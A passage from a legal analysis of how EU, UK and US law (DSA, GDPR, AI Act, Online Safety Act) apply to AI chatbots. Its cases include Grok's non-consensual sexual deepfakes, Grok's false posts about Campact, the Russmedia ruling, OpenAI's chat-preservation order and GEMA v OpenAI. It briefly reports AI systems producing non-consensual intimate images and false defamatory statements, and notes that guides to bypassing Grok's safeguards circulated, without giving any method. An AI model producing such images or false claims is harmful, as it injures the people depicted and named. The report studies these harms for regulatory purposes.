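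| European Commission | X, under the DSA | 26 January 2026 | Still investigating on 3 December 2026 |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | X and xAI, under UK data protection law | 3 February 2026 | Opening of the investigation |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | X, under the GDPR | 17 February 2026 | Opening of the inquiry |

Authorities elsewhere acted too. The law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* mentions a similar inquiry in California.

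The DSA fully covered images that users made and shared on X. Under it, X was a very large platform that had to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission supervised it. Article 34 also requires a new assessment before a platform launches a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Yet Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. In one report, X accepted that child sexual abuse material was a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread on the platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle's full study has not yet appeared, but X's reports are public, so other researchers can check the omission.

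Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. An assessment that included Grok would have had to address its staffing and scale. Its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the *Washington Post*, while one estimate put its monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use this case to define "related system" and to stop platforms from leaving integrated services out of their assessments at will. Such a definition would also help settle how far OpenAI's assessment of ChatGPT has to extend.

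The Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) is investigating the same images as a use of personal data, examining their apparent creation and publication through Grok functions "within the X platform". The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission investigates X over ‘nudification’ of images via Grok* (2026) lists among the issues whether X had a lawful basis and whether it built privacy into the design. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, adds the duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment, and quotes the deputy commissioner as saying that the authority is lead supervisor for X across the EU. The Data Protection Commission (2025) had already opened an inquiry in April 2025 into the use of X users' public posts to train Grok. Both inquiries concern X, and neither announcement names xAI or the separate Grok service outside X as a subject of investigation.

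### Why Ofcom could not reach the stand-alone chatbot

Ofcom explained on 3 February 2026 why its investigation covered only X. Broadly, the Online Safety Act regulates search services, services that publish pornography, and services on which users share content with one another. The act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornographic content.

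The act can cover a chatbot without covering everything the chatbot produces. It generally covers images created without an internet search only if they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot. On X, other people could see the images that Grok produced, so X's duties to protect users from illegal content applied. In the stand-alone Grok service, someone could create an illegal image in a private exchange with the chatbot. Ofcom concluded that it was "currently unable to investigate" the creation of such images in private exchanges.

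Ofcom did consider whether xAI was breaking another rule, which requires services that publish pornography to use highly effective age checks. That rule keeps children from seeing such images but does not protect the people shown in them. The Online Safety Act could therefore give xAI a role, a duty and a regulator, but the duty would not address the harm to those people.

Later events made the line between the two services less clear. In June 2026, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that the magazine *Wired* had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still accessible on Grok.com. If users of that site can see one another's images, Ofcom's exception for content that users can share might apply to the site after all.

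The UK first changed the law for users. Sharing an intimate image without the person's consent was already a crime, and since 6 February 2026 creating or requesting one without consent has also been unlawful. The government announced plans covering tools and companies. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) described a January proposal to ban nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude images, through the Crime and Policing Bill. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, cites a *Financial Times* report that the government would seek powers to bring chatbots such as Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT clearly within the Online Safety Act.

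Meanwhile Ofcom used its existing powers. Its staff tested X and Grok on X in February and March with their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. In September Ofcom told companies that time was running out to add safeguards against the circulation of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. That warning again concerns the spread of images on a platform, so it does not cover an image that one person makes in a private exchange with a chatbot.

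Ofcom had narrowed its investigation of X by October, according to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults could, in certain circumstances, access pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. It said the problem with age checks was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

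### The EU's new prohibition

The EU responded by changing the law for developers. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who led the negotiations, said there was "perceived to be a lacuna" in how the law dealt with deepfakes, and that the AI Omnibus offered a chance to address it (Euronews (2026)). Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the DSA can bind a platform that builds in an AI tool, as X did, but may not reach a stand-alone nudification app. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported a provisional deal in May on a ban. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

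The prohibition covers two kinds of material. The first is realistic images, video, audio or similar material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, that is generated or manipulated without that person's explicit consent. The second is child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material.

A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system whose intended purpose is to produce such material. It also breaks the ban when the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that users can reach without significant technical modification, and the safeguards are inadequate, as in the earlier example of the colleague's photograph. Adequate safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making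 such material.

This second route matters for a general chatbot such as Grok, whose purpose is not to undress people. According to the recitals, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They may include cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The provider must also expect users to try to bypass the safeguards. Clubic reported in June that guides to bypassing Grok's restrictions were circulating publicly, so a provider could hardly call such misuse unforeseeable.

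xAI was already the provider of stand-alone Grok under the EU AI Act, and the ban now gives it a specific duty that the Act previously lacked. The AI Office supervises xAI here because the same company develops the model and the chatbot. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Supervision is less certain for small apps that run on someone else's model. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* quotes a national communications regulator that, months before the ban's start date, did not yet know how the AI Office and the national authorities would share the work.

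Under the first-point-of-entry rule in the recitals, supervisors of Grok inside X should begin with X's DSA risk assessment, but X's three reports so far did not mention Grok. The AI Office can investigate a breach of the ban without waiting for a better report, but the harm would already have occurred.

### Whether overlapping laws closed the gap

Not everyone agreed that the EU needed a new ban. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told members of the European Parliament that existing laws, starting with the DSA and its many open procedures, were enough to ensure a degree of compliance (Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*). Her answer implies a general reply to worries about gaps, that when many laws apply to one company, one of them will usually cover what another misses.

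The reply is right that both the DSA and the GDPR covered the images on X itself. Vergnolle similarly asks whether new provisions are a better way forward than vigorous enforcement of the existing ones. The Commission's case had been open for more than ten months when the ban took effect, and a new prohibition does not by itself make investigations faster. Grok on X was therefore a failure of compliance and enforcement, and fell outside the strict definition of a gap.

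Overlapping laws covered even the stand-alone Grok service better than Ofcom's statement suggests. The ICO is investigating both X and xAI over the development and deployment of Grok. It is examining whether the companies used personal data lawfully and had appropriate safeguards against harmful manipulated images made from such data. Data protection law therefore gave the ICO power over private exchanges with Grok that the Online Safety Act left outside Ofcom's powers, at least when the image showed a real person. In the EU, the GDPR offers a similar route in principle, although the Irish authority confined its announced inquiry to X.

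Data protection law is still only a partial substitute. An image of a child who does not exist may contain nobody's personal data, so data protection law may not cover it, but the new EU ban and British criminal law both do. The remedies also differ. The ICO starts by asking whether a company used people's data properly, and it may not reach an answer until long after an image has spread.

The overlap was also uneven. All four European proceedings in the table concern X, and only the ICO's also covers xAI, although xAI trained the model and its safeguards help determine what Grok will draw on X and elsewhere. *Wired*'s finding fits this pattern, since the images it found in June were on Grok.com, which had received less attention from regulators. Dozens of images are weak evidence about a service with millions of users, but they show that the restrictions announced in January had not solved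 the problem there.

In the United States, private lawsuits address some of these harms. Vergnolle cites a complaint alleging that xAI failed to implement "industry-standard guardrails". Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that xAI has sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, while other suits argue that xAI is responsible for what Grok generates. A court could find both the user and the company responsible. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock market listing, which is enough to influence the company's decisions. But lawsuits depend on victims who know what happened and can afford to sue, and no authority checks the safeguards before more images are generated.

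The first days of the new ban offer little evidence about its effect. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. The operators of such sites may be harder to reach than xAI. Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta for information, which suggests that it also intends to address the problem through large companies it already supervises.

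The ban does not cover some of the images that caused the scandal, even if the AI Office enforces it well. The recitals exclude realistic, partially nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. A picture that puts a real colleague in a bikini without her consent will usually fall under that exclusion, although X's restrictions in January were aimed at such pictures. The DSA's duty to assess risks to fundamental rights still applies if someone posts the picture on X. But if someone makes it in stand-alone Grok and emails it around the office, xAI has no specific duty under the AI Act to prevent it, and the colleague has to rely mainly on data protection law.

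## Duties that pull against each other

Two legal duties strictly conflict only if a company that fully meets one must breach the other. Most clashes that companies complain about are tensions, where the company can meet both duties but must spend money, compromise on product design or give up some legal protection. Others are duplication, where two laws make the company do similar work twice.

Duplication is the easiest of these to fix. According to the EDPB's guidelines, a very large platform that identifies systemic risks under the DSA will probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. The second assessment takes time but does not make users less safe. Legislators can remove such overlap by letting compliance with one law count under another. The European Parliament and Council told the European Commission to specify by August 2027 which AI Act requirements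 it may limit for AI in some products already covered by other EU safety laws, provided those laws protect people at least as well.

Guidance on acceptable compromises can ease a tension. In a strict conflict, a legislator or a court has to decide which duty comes first.

### The hosting exemption and the duties of a controller

On 1 August 2018, an unidentified person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. *Press Release No 150/25* (2025) from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reports that a court in Cluj-Napoca awarded the woman €7,000. A second court found for Russmedia because it was merely a host, and a third asked the CJEU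 how the two relevant laws fitted together.

Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 contained the hosting exemption that is now in Article 6 of the DSA. Russmedia had not known about the advertisement and acted quickly once it did, as the exemption requires. But under the GDPR, a controller must have a lawful basis from the moment it publishes personal data. Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, including claims, true or false, about someone's sex life.

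In *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided on 2 December 2025, the CJEU held that the marketplace was a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements. It must therefore identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies. It must also take measures to stop other websites from copying such advertisements unlawfully. The hosting exemption does not release it from any of these duties.

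*Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) explains why the CJEU found Russmedia to be a controller even though it had not written the advertisement. Russmedia's terms allowed it to reproduce, modify and pass on users' content for its own purposes, it accepted anonymous advertisements, and it set the parameters for how they spread. The CJEU seems to have listed these as alternatives, so one might be enough. Many online services have similar terms and let people post anonymously.

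### The ban on general monitoring

The e-Commerce Directive prohibited member states from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store, and Article 8 of the DSA keeps that ban. The CJEU stated that the checks it required of Russmedia could not count as general monitoring, but it did not explain why. Yet a marketplace may have to scan every advertisement to find the few with sensitive data. *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (Keller, 2026) argues that such a duty would have counted as general monitoring under the CJEU's earlier judgments, because the host must review every post and judge for itself whether it is lawful.

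Erik Tuchtfeld makes a similar criticism in Verfassungsblog's *A General Obligation to Monitor* (2025). When the CJEU upheld copyright filters in 2022, it spent 41 paragraphs on the question and relied on safeguards for lawful speech that legislators had written into the copyright directive. In *Russmedia*, the court considered no such safeguards. The criticism of the reasoning is persuasive, but the outcome is easier to defend on the facts, because the site accepted anonymous advertisements and should have known that some would contain sensitive data.

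*Russmedia* does not create a strict conflict between the GDPR and the hosting exemption. The exemption protects hosts from liability but does not require them to leave posts unchecked, and the ban on general monitoring restrains public authorities. A marketplace can therefore screen its advertisements without breaching either law.

However, a host that screens posts may learn of facts that reveal other illegality, such as trademark infringement, and may then lose its exemption for those claims. Under the DSA, a host does not lose the exemption solely because it investigates voluntarily or complies with the law, but Keller thinks the risk remains and that cautious platforms will delete lawful posts to avoid it. Checking advertisers' identities also means collecting more personal data, which Heise's *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ* calls a paradox.

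Keller's article also points to a potential strict conflict. When a host removes a post, the DSA requires it to inform the user and allow an appeal. But data protection authorities and courts have said that when a search engine removes a page from its results under the "right to be forgotten", the search engine generally may not notify the website. If courts extended that rule to hosts, the DSA would require a notice that the GDPR prohibited.

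A platform can probably reconcile two other duties that appear to conflict. *Russmedia* requires a platform to hinder the copying of sensitive advertisements, while the DSA requires very large platforms to give researchers access to data. The Commission fined X €40 million for denying researchers access and trying to prevent them from scraping (collecting posts automatically), and it rejected X's argument that the GDPR prevented it from allowing this. A platform could meet both duties by blocking unlawful republication and giving researchers controlled access to the data.

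### How far *Russmedia* extends

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, the authority that deals with Facebook, Instagram and YouTube within Germany, reads the judgment more narrowly than its critics fear. Its *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026) accepts that a social network can be a controller of users' posts if it spreads them in its own interest, for instance by ranking them for profit. But it finds no general duty to monitor posts or identify users. It considers checks before publication appropriate mainly for commercial accounts, where they interfere less with free expression. For private users' posts, the network's duty normally begins when it receives a report. It must then remove the content and take reasonable steps against essentially identical posts.

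This compromise would make much of the conflict manageable. But it is one authority's view, and German courts have yet to rule on the point. Renate Künast, a former minister, wants Facebook to stop a false quotation from reappearing, and the Federal Court of Justice suspended their case to wait for *Russmedia*. In the United Kingdom, Woods notes, courts may consider CJEU judgments made after 2020 but need not follow them, and an older Northern Irish case suggested that the hosting exemption could apply to data protection claims.

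The CJEU has since narrowed the exemption for claims outside data protection too. *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) discusses two such judgments. In June 2026, in a case about the driving app Coyote, the CJEU ruled that a host can lose the exemption if its algorithms control what users see. De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)* explains that this happens when the algorithms do more than categorise and index users' information, and determine in the provider's own interest whether, how and in what order it appears. In July 2026, the CJEU ruled that Google could not rely on the exemption for YouTube channels whose content it had examined before agreeing to share revenue with them.

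The DSA may require a very large platform to adjust its algorithms to reduce systemic risks. Baneke and colleagues see an inherent tension between that work and the neutrality on which the exemption depends. The platform could reply that it makes those changes to protect the public, while the *Coyote* test concerns control in the provider's own interest. But ranking systems usually serve both purposes, so a court would find the two purposes hard to separate.

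The first national rulings do not favour the large platforms. *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) describes a case that the financial education company Finanzfluss and its co-founder brought over fake investment advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The claimants had reported more than 250 infringements in one month and employed someone full-time to find them. Meta argued that it was a neutral host, but the Frankfurt Regional Court ruled against it on 16 September 2026.

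### What this means for stored AI content

The Hamburg authority confines the *Russmedia* duties to services where users can make content available to an unlimited number of people. A chatbot that stores a private conversation for one user is not such a service. The AI company is still the controller for storing the conversation, but it has no publication to check.

A public gallery of AI images or a directory of shared bots is closer to the Romanian marketplace. The company usually ranks the entries, and its terms may give it broad rights to use them. If someone publishes a sexual image of a real colleague there, the company is likely to be a joint controller with that user. After the Grok scandal, it could hardly deny that it should have known such images were possible.

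The objection about general monitoring is weaker here than it was for Russmedia. The company's own model generated the image from the user's photograph and request, so the company can check both during generation without searching other material. The AI Act's new ban on nudification tools already pushes providers to filter at that stage. The hosting exemption also fits such images poorly, because it protects a host for information that users supply, and here the company supplied at least part of the content.

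AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* notes that Grok's outputs on X become public by default, whereas users of a stand-alone chatbot choose whether to share them. A company that publishes outputs by default therefore takes on a publisher's duties for the personal data in images that a private chatbot would have shown to only one person.

### Keeping chat logs that users want deleted

In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order arose from a copyright case against the company by *The New York Times* and other publishers. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

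The GDPR, by contrast, lets a company keep identifiable data no longer than its purposes require (Article 5) and gives people a right to have their data erased (Article 17). OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as most business customers who used the API. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers whose contracts meant that OpenAI stored nothing. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that it also covered supposedly temporary chats.

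OpenAI argued in court that the order conflicted with the GDPR. Judge Stein rejected its arguments and stressed that OpenAI's terms of service allowed it to preserve data for legal reasons, according to Dataconomy. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the order as unlawful abroad, because it was defending itself against the people who wanted the evidence. Asked on its information page whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI answered that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not match its privacy standards.

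The GDPR leaves some room for such orders, because the right to erasure does not apply where a company needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. But the "legal obligation" ground for processing data covers only obligations in EU or member-state law, so an American order does not qualify. OpenAI would have had to show that its legitimate interests justified keeping the chats of huge numbers of people who had nothing to do with newspapers, which is hard to do.

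The conflict was sharper for business customers, for whom OpenAI is a processor. A processor may use personal data only on the customer's instructions unless EU or national law requires otherwise. If a European insurer told OpenAI to delete its clients' letters and the American court told OpenAI to keep them, OpenAI could not obey both, which comes close to a strict conflict. For private users, where OpenAI is the controller and can weigh interests itself, the conflict was more open to argument.

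The dispute ended by agreement. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 9 October 2025) ended the duty to save new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

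Europeans thus received better treatment than Americans, though OpenAI had kept some of the Europeans' deleted chats for more than four months. As an exception, OpenAI must keep saving the output of accounts linked to a list of websites that the publishers identified, wherever the requests come from. The list includes two Spanish and two British web addresses, so the American duty may still apply to some European accounts.

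No law determined whether the American order or the GDPR took precedence. The parties chose a geographical boundary because it suited both of them, and other litigants could choose a different one or none.

### Testing for bias with sensitive data

A company needs to know which applicants are disabled to test whether its recruitment software rejects them unusually often. Article 10 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to look for such biases and correct them. Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits the use of data about health, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Sex and age are not on that list, so a test for bias against women does not raise the same problem.

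The AI Act originally contained a narrow exception for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council replaced it with a broader one, Article 4a. They reasoned that bias can also result from a customer's use of a system and can arise in systems and models outside the high-risk category. The GDPR permits the use of sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest if a law provides for it, as Article 4a does.

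The article permits the use of sensitive data only where it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and it sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
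- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The company's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Providers of high-risk systems have a duty to look for bias, as well as permission to use sensitive data to do so. For recruitment software, the duty starts only in December 2027, but the permission already applies so that providers can prepare. Other providers and all deployers have the permission without the duty. For example, a company that builds a general chatbot may use sensitive data to test it for bias under the same conditions, but Article 4a does not require it to do so.

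Article 4a resolves the conflict between the two laws, but the fourth condition may cause trouble when the work is divided between companies. An employer may hold the data about its applicants' disabilities while the software company has the expertise to find and correct the bias. Read literally, the condition prevents the employer from giving the software company access to that data. The employer could run the test itself and share only the results, or the software company might argue that a processor acting for the employer is not another party. The text does not settle whether that argument is correct, and the answer will affect whether the software company can find out what is wrong with its software.

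### Reading conversations to find danger

Data minimisation, another principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, limits a company to the personal data it needs. A company that looks for dangerous requests or signs of distress has to analyse very many harmless conversations to find a few worrying ones. Article 7 of the DSA protects hosts that voluntarily search for illegal content, but it neither requires the search nor permits it under the GDPR. In a general comment on the EDPB's draft guidelines, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) said that each use of data prompted by the DSA needs its own basis under the GDPR.

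The final guidelines, from September 2026, provide a basis for voluntary detection. According to the EDPB's report on its consultation, that basis may be "legitimate interest", which requires the company to weigh its reasons for searching against the interests of the people whose data it uses. The EDPB also added an acknowledgement that detecting illegal content often requires personal data. Under the draft, companies were expected to carry out an impact assessment where such searches carried a high risk, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB adopts guidelines on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025).

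For a chatbot, this helps most with clearly illegal material, such as a request for sexual images of a child. It helps less with the despairing user described earlier, because despair is not illegal content and so Article 7 does not cover searching for it. The conversation will probably also contain health data, and legitimate interest does not lift the ban on using sensitive data. The company would need a further exception, such as explicit consent, and there is no equivalent of Article 4a for detecting a user in danger.

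Article 28 of the DSA requires online platforms to protect minors and prohibits showing them advertising based on profiling. In its guidelines, the EDPB accepts that these duties can count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, provided the platform can demonstrate that its use of data is necessary and proportionate. The EDPB also states that platforms should avoid age checks that allow them to identify users unambiguously, and should not permanently store a user's age or age range on the basis of Article 28 alone.

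Companies and other respondents objected that they need to store a child's age to adapt settings as the child grows up. In the final version, the EDPB acknowledged that a legal basis outside the DSA might justify storing it. This eases the tension, but each platform has to find that basis itself.

Article 28 of the DSA applies only to online platforms, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Unless ChatGPT's shared bots also make it a platform, its owner cannot use Article 28 to justify estimating users' ages. The owner must still assess the risks to minors under Article 34, but that article largely leaves the choice of protective measures to the company. A social network and a chatbot may therefore need different grounds under the GDPR for the same age check, because they have different roles under the DSA.

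Minimisation can also reduce danger, because a chatbot that keeps no long-term profile of a vulnerable user has less material for manipulating that person. However, it is less likely to detect that the person's condition is getting worse. The guidelines require the company to justify its choice between these aims but do not specify which should take priority.

### Clauses that preserve both laws

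Legislators expected these laws to overlap, so they usually added a clause stating that a new law is "without prejudice" to an older one, or does not affect it. Article 2(5) of the AI Act leaves the DSA's liability rules for intermediaries unaffected. Article 2(7) does the same for the GDPR, apart from the AI Act's Article 4a and Article 59, which concerns the reuse of personal data in supervised test environments. The DSA is without prejudice to EU data protection law.

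Such a clause works well when the two laws cover separate matters, such as liability for one image and the safety of a product. Suppose the example company's model generates a nude image of a user's colleague, and the user posts it. Article 2(5) preserves whatever protection the company has as a host against a claim for damages, but it does not stop the AI Office from fining the company for marketing a model-based system without adequate safeguards.

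The clause fails when both laws answer the same question differently, because it preserves both rules without establishing which prevails. In *Russmedia*, the question was whether a host was responsible for an advertisement before it knew about the ad. The e-Commerce Directive did not apply to matters covered by data protection law, while the GDPR was without prejudice to the directive's liability rules, so each law deferred to the other.

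The CJEU gave the GDPR priority over the hosting exemption. It interpreted the GDPR's clause to mean only that a host may still rely on the exemption in matters other than data protection. This may change under the DSA, which drops the directive's wording that it "shall not apply" to data protection and uses "without prejudice" instead. Woods thinks it is unclear whether the new wording would change the result. The Hamburg authority expects the same outcome, since the exemption is almost identical and data protection is a fundamental right.

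### Legal obligations and special laws

Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR allows a controller to use personal data where it must do so to comply with a legal obligation. This resolves a conflict when another law clearly requires a particular use. For example, the EDPB considers it the most appropriate ground for using the data that a platform needs to meet the DSA's rules on labelling advertisements.

The cases above show three weak points in the method. It does not cover searches that a company undertakes voluntarily, and it helps little with a broad duty to reduce risks, because the company cannot easily show that the law required this particular use of data. It also excludes obligations under foreign law, such as the American preservation order, and does not by itself permit the use of sensitive data.

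Special legislation can overcome these weaknesses because legislators decide which duty takes priority and on what conditions. Article 4a does this for bias, and the copyright directive did so for upload filters by limiting the hosting exemption and adding protection for lawful uses. But a special law covers only the conflict legislators had in mind. For example, Article 4a lets a company examine health data to check whether its model discriminates against depressed users, but not to check whether one of them is in danger.

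When no special law settles a clash between duties, the courts decide which duty comes first, and that can take a long time. More than seven years passed between the advertisement on publi24.ro and the CJEU's ruling. The court also decides only the cases that reach it, and Keller notes that Russmedia, a small company, did not manage to file a brief there. She expects lawyers to advise platforms to screen uploads, remove content quickly and settle claims early, which would give courts few chances to decide how far the ruling extends.

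## When a company describes itself differently to different authorities

Courts and regulators get much of their information about a chatbot from the company that runs it. The most favorable description of the same product differs from law to law, so a company has reasons to call itself a search engine in one dispute and a toolmaker in the next. Both descriptions can be true, because a single chatbot may search the web, store conversations and write text of its own.

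| Where the question arises | Description that helps | Why it helps | What it costs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim over a false statement in the EU | Search engine or host | Liability usually starts only after notice | DSA duties, which grow with the number of users |
| Copyright claim over a reply | Maker of a tool | The user made the copy | Under the AI Act, the maker must prevent some foreseeable misuse |
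| American claim over an injury | Speaker | Constitutional protection of speech | A weaker claim that the words came from someone else |
| Complaint about a business customer's data | Processor | The customer answers for the purpose | No right to train on the data |
| Sale of shares | Developer of rapidly improving models | Investors pay for growth | Safety thresholds tied to capability |

No authority sees all these accounts. A data protection authority has the answers to its own questions, a court has the pleadings in one case, and the US Federal Trade Commission has whatever it obtained in its 2026 inquiries. Some court material is also confidential. In the copyright case described next, the Munich court issued two secrecy orders, which the claimant asked it to lift.

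Some scholars think the intermediary label fits generative AI. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, treats generative AI as the next step after search engines and social media, and considers the DSA better suited than the AI Act to its effects on public debate. Abiri wants platform duties to come with the label and discusses reforming liability shields such as Section 230, whereas AI companies in court have mostly sought that protection.

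### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued two OpenAI companies, one Irish and one American, over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and the chatbot answered without searching the web. The replies contained recognisable parts of the lyrics mixed with invented lines. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data.

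The Munich Regional Court I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) records several ways OpenAI described itself. OpenAI said that its models held no identifiable copy of any text, and that the user alone made any copy because the prompt determined the content and started the process. It argued that if it could be liable at all, the court should adjust the standard, as other courts had done for search engines and platforms. It also called itself a research organisation, arguing that the group did scientific research and its parent was not profit-oriented. That status would have given it more freedom to copy works for analysis.

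The court rejected all of these on 11 November 2025. "The defendants, not the users, are responsible for this," it said in a statement quoted by Euronews. OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and run the training that led them to memorise the lyrics, whereas GEMA's questions supplied no content. A hosting platform only provides infrastructure for what others do, and case law sets extra conditions for holding such an indirect participant liable. The court would not let OpenAI use those conditions to escape liability for its own act.

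The plea about research failed because OpenAI had not claimed to meet either of the conditions for an organisation with commercial aims. Such an organisation qualifies only if it reinvests all its profits in research or has a state-recognised mandate in the public interest.

The court accepted that a user who provokes an output may become responsible for it. As an example, OpenAI submitted a riddle of 13 small tasks, including six times six and the surname of a German goalkeeper. The answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought the riddle supported GEMA because it was so different from GEMA's plain questions.

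In a safety case, a company could invoke that exception by arguing that a user's elaborate prompt had provoked its chatbot into producing a nude image. The argument might help against a claim for damages, but much less under the AI Act's new ban, since the provider must expect users to try to bypass its safeguards.

The judgment is not final. A case tracker's entry, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists it as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the judges also referred to a Hungarian case before the CJEU, C-250/25, which was to clarify the same questions of interpretation. The same chamber has since ruled against Suno, which makes an AI music generator, and its order of 31 July 2026 also covers copying for training purposes in the United States (LG München I (2026)).

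### Google's summaries and Grok's posts

A different chamber of the Munich court dealt with a search engine that also writes text. People who searched Google for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, saw an AI-generated summary above the links. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices.

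Google argued that it was acting only as a search engine, automatically displaying other people's information. It said it was not the controller of the data, did not adopt the content as its own, and had to act only once notified of an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026, in interim proceedings, LG München I (2026) largely sided with the publisher. The court held that Google could not rely on the hosting exemption in the DSA because the summary evaluated its sources in new wording and connected the publisher to another company, although none of the linked pages did so.

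The court also considered how accepting Google's description would affect victims. They could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because those websites had never made the statement. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false statement that took some effort to check.

The judges attributed the summary to Google and added that Google was its provider "also" in the sense of the AI Act. That act gave the publisher no claim and the court did not apply it, but the remark shows how a role under one law can support a finding under another.

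The Hamburg case arose from a reply in German that Grok's account on X posted to a user on 6 August 2025. The reply listed organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding, including Campact, which runs political campaigns and denies receiving state money. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that Campact obtained an interim injunction against xAI.

In its order of 23 September 2025 (LG Hamburg, 2025), the court held that xAI had made the statements its own by presenting them on an account it operated, and that it made no difference that an AI had written them. The court pointed out that Grok describes its statements as based on facts, which gives users a reason to trust them. xAI had an opportunity to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true. The tracker's entry, *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, lists the case's current status as unknown.

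The Hamburg order treats xAI as the author of Grok's posts, which complicates X's position as a host. Under the DSA, a host loses its liability exemption when the user who supplied the information acts under the host's authority or control. This wording does not clearly apply if xAI directs X rather than the reverse, so their group could try to keep X's exemption for text that xAI generated.

### Speech, product and Section 230

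Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's Character.AI app. Character Technologies argued that the chatbots' replies were speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and that its users had a right to receive it. Garcia argued that the app was a defective product.

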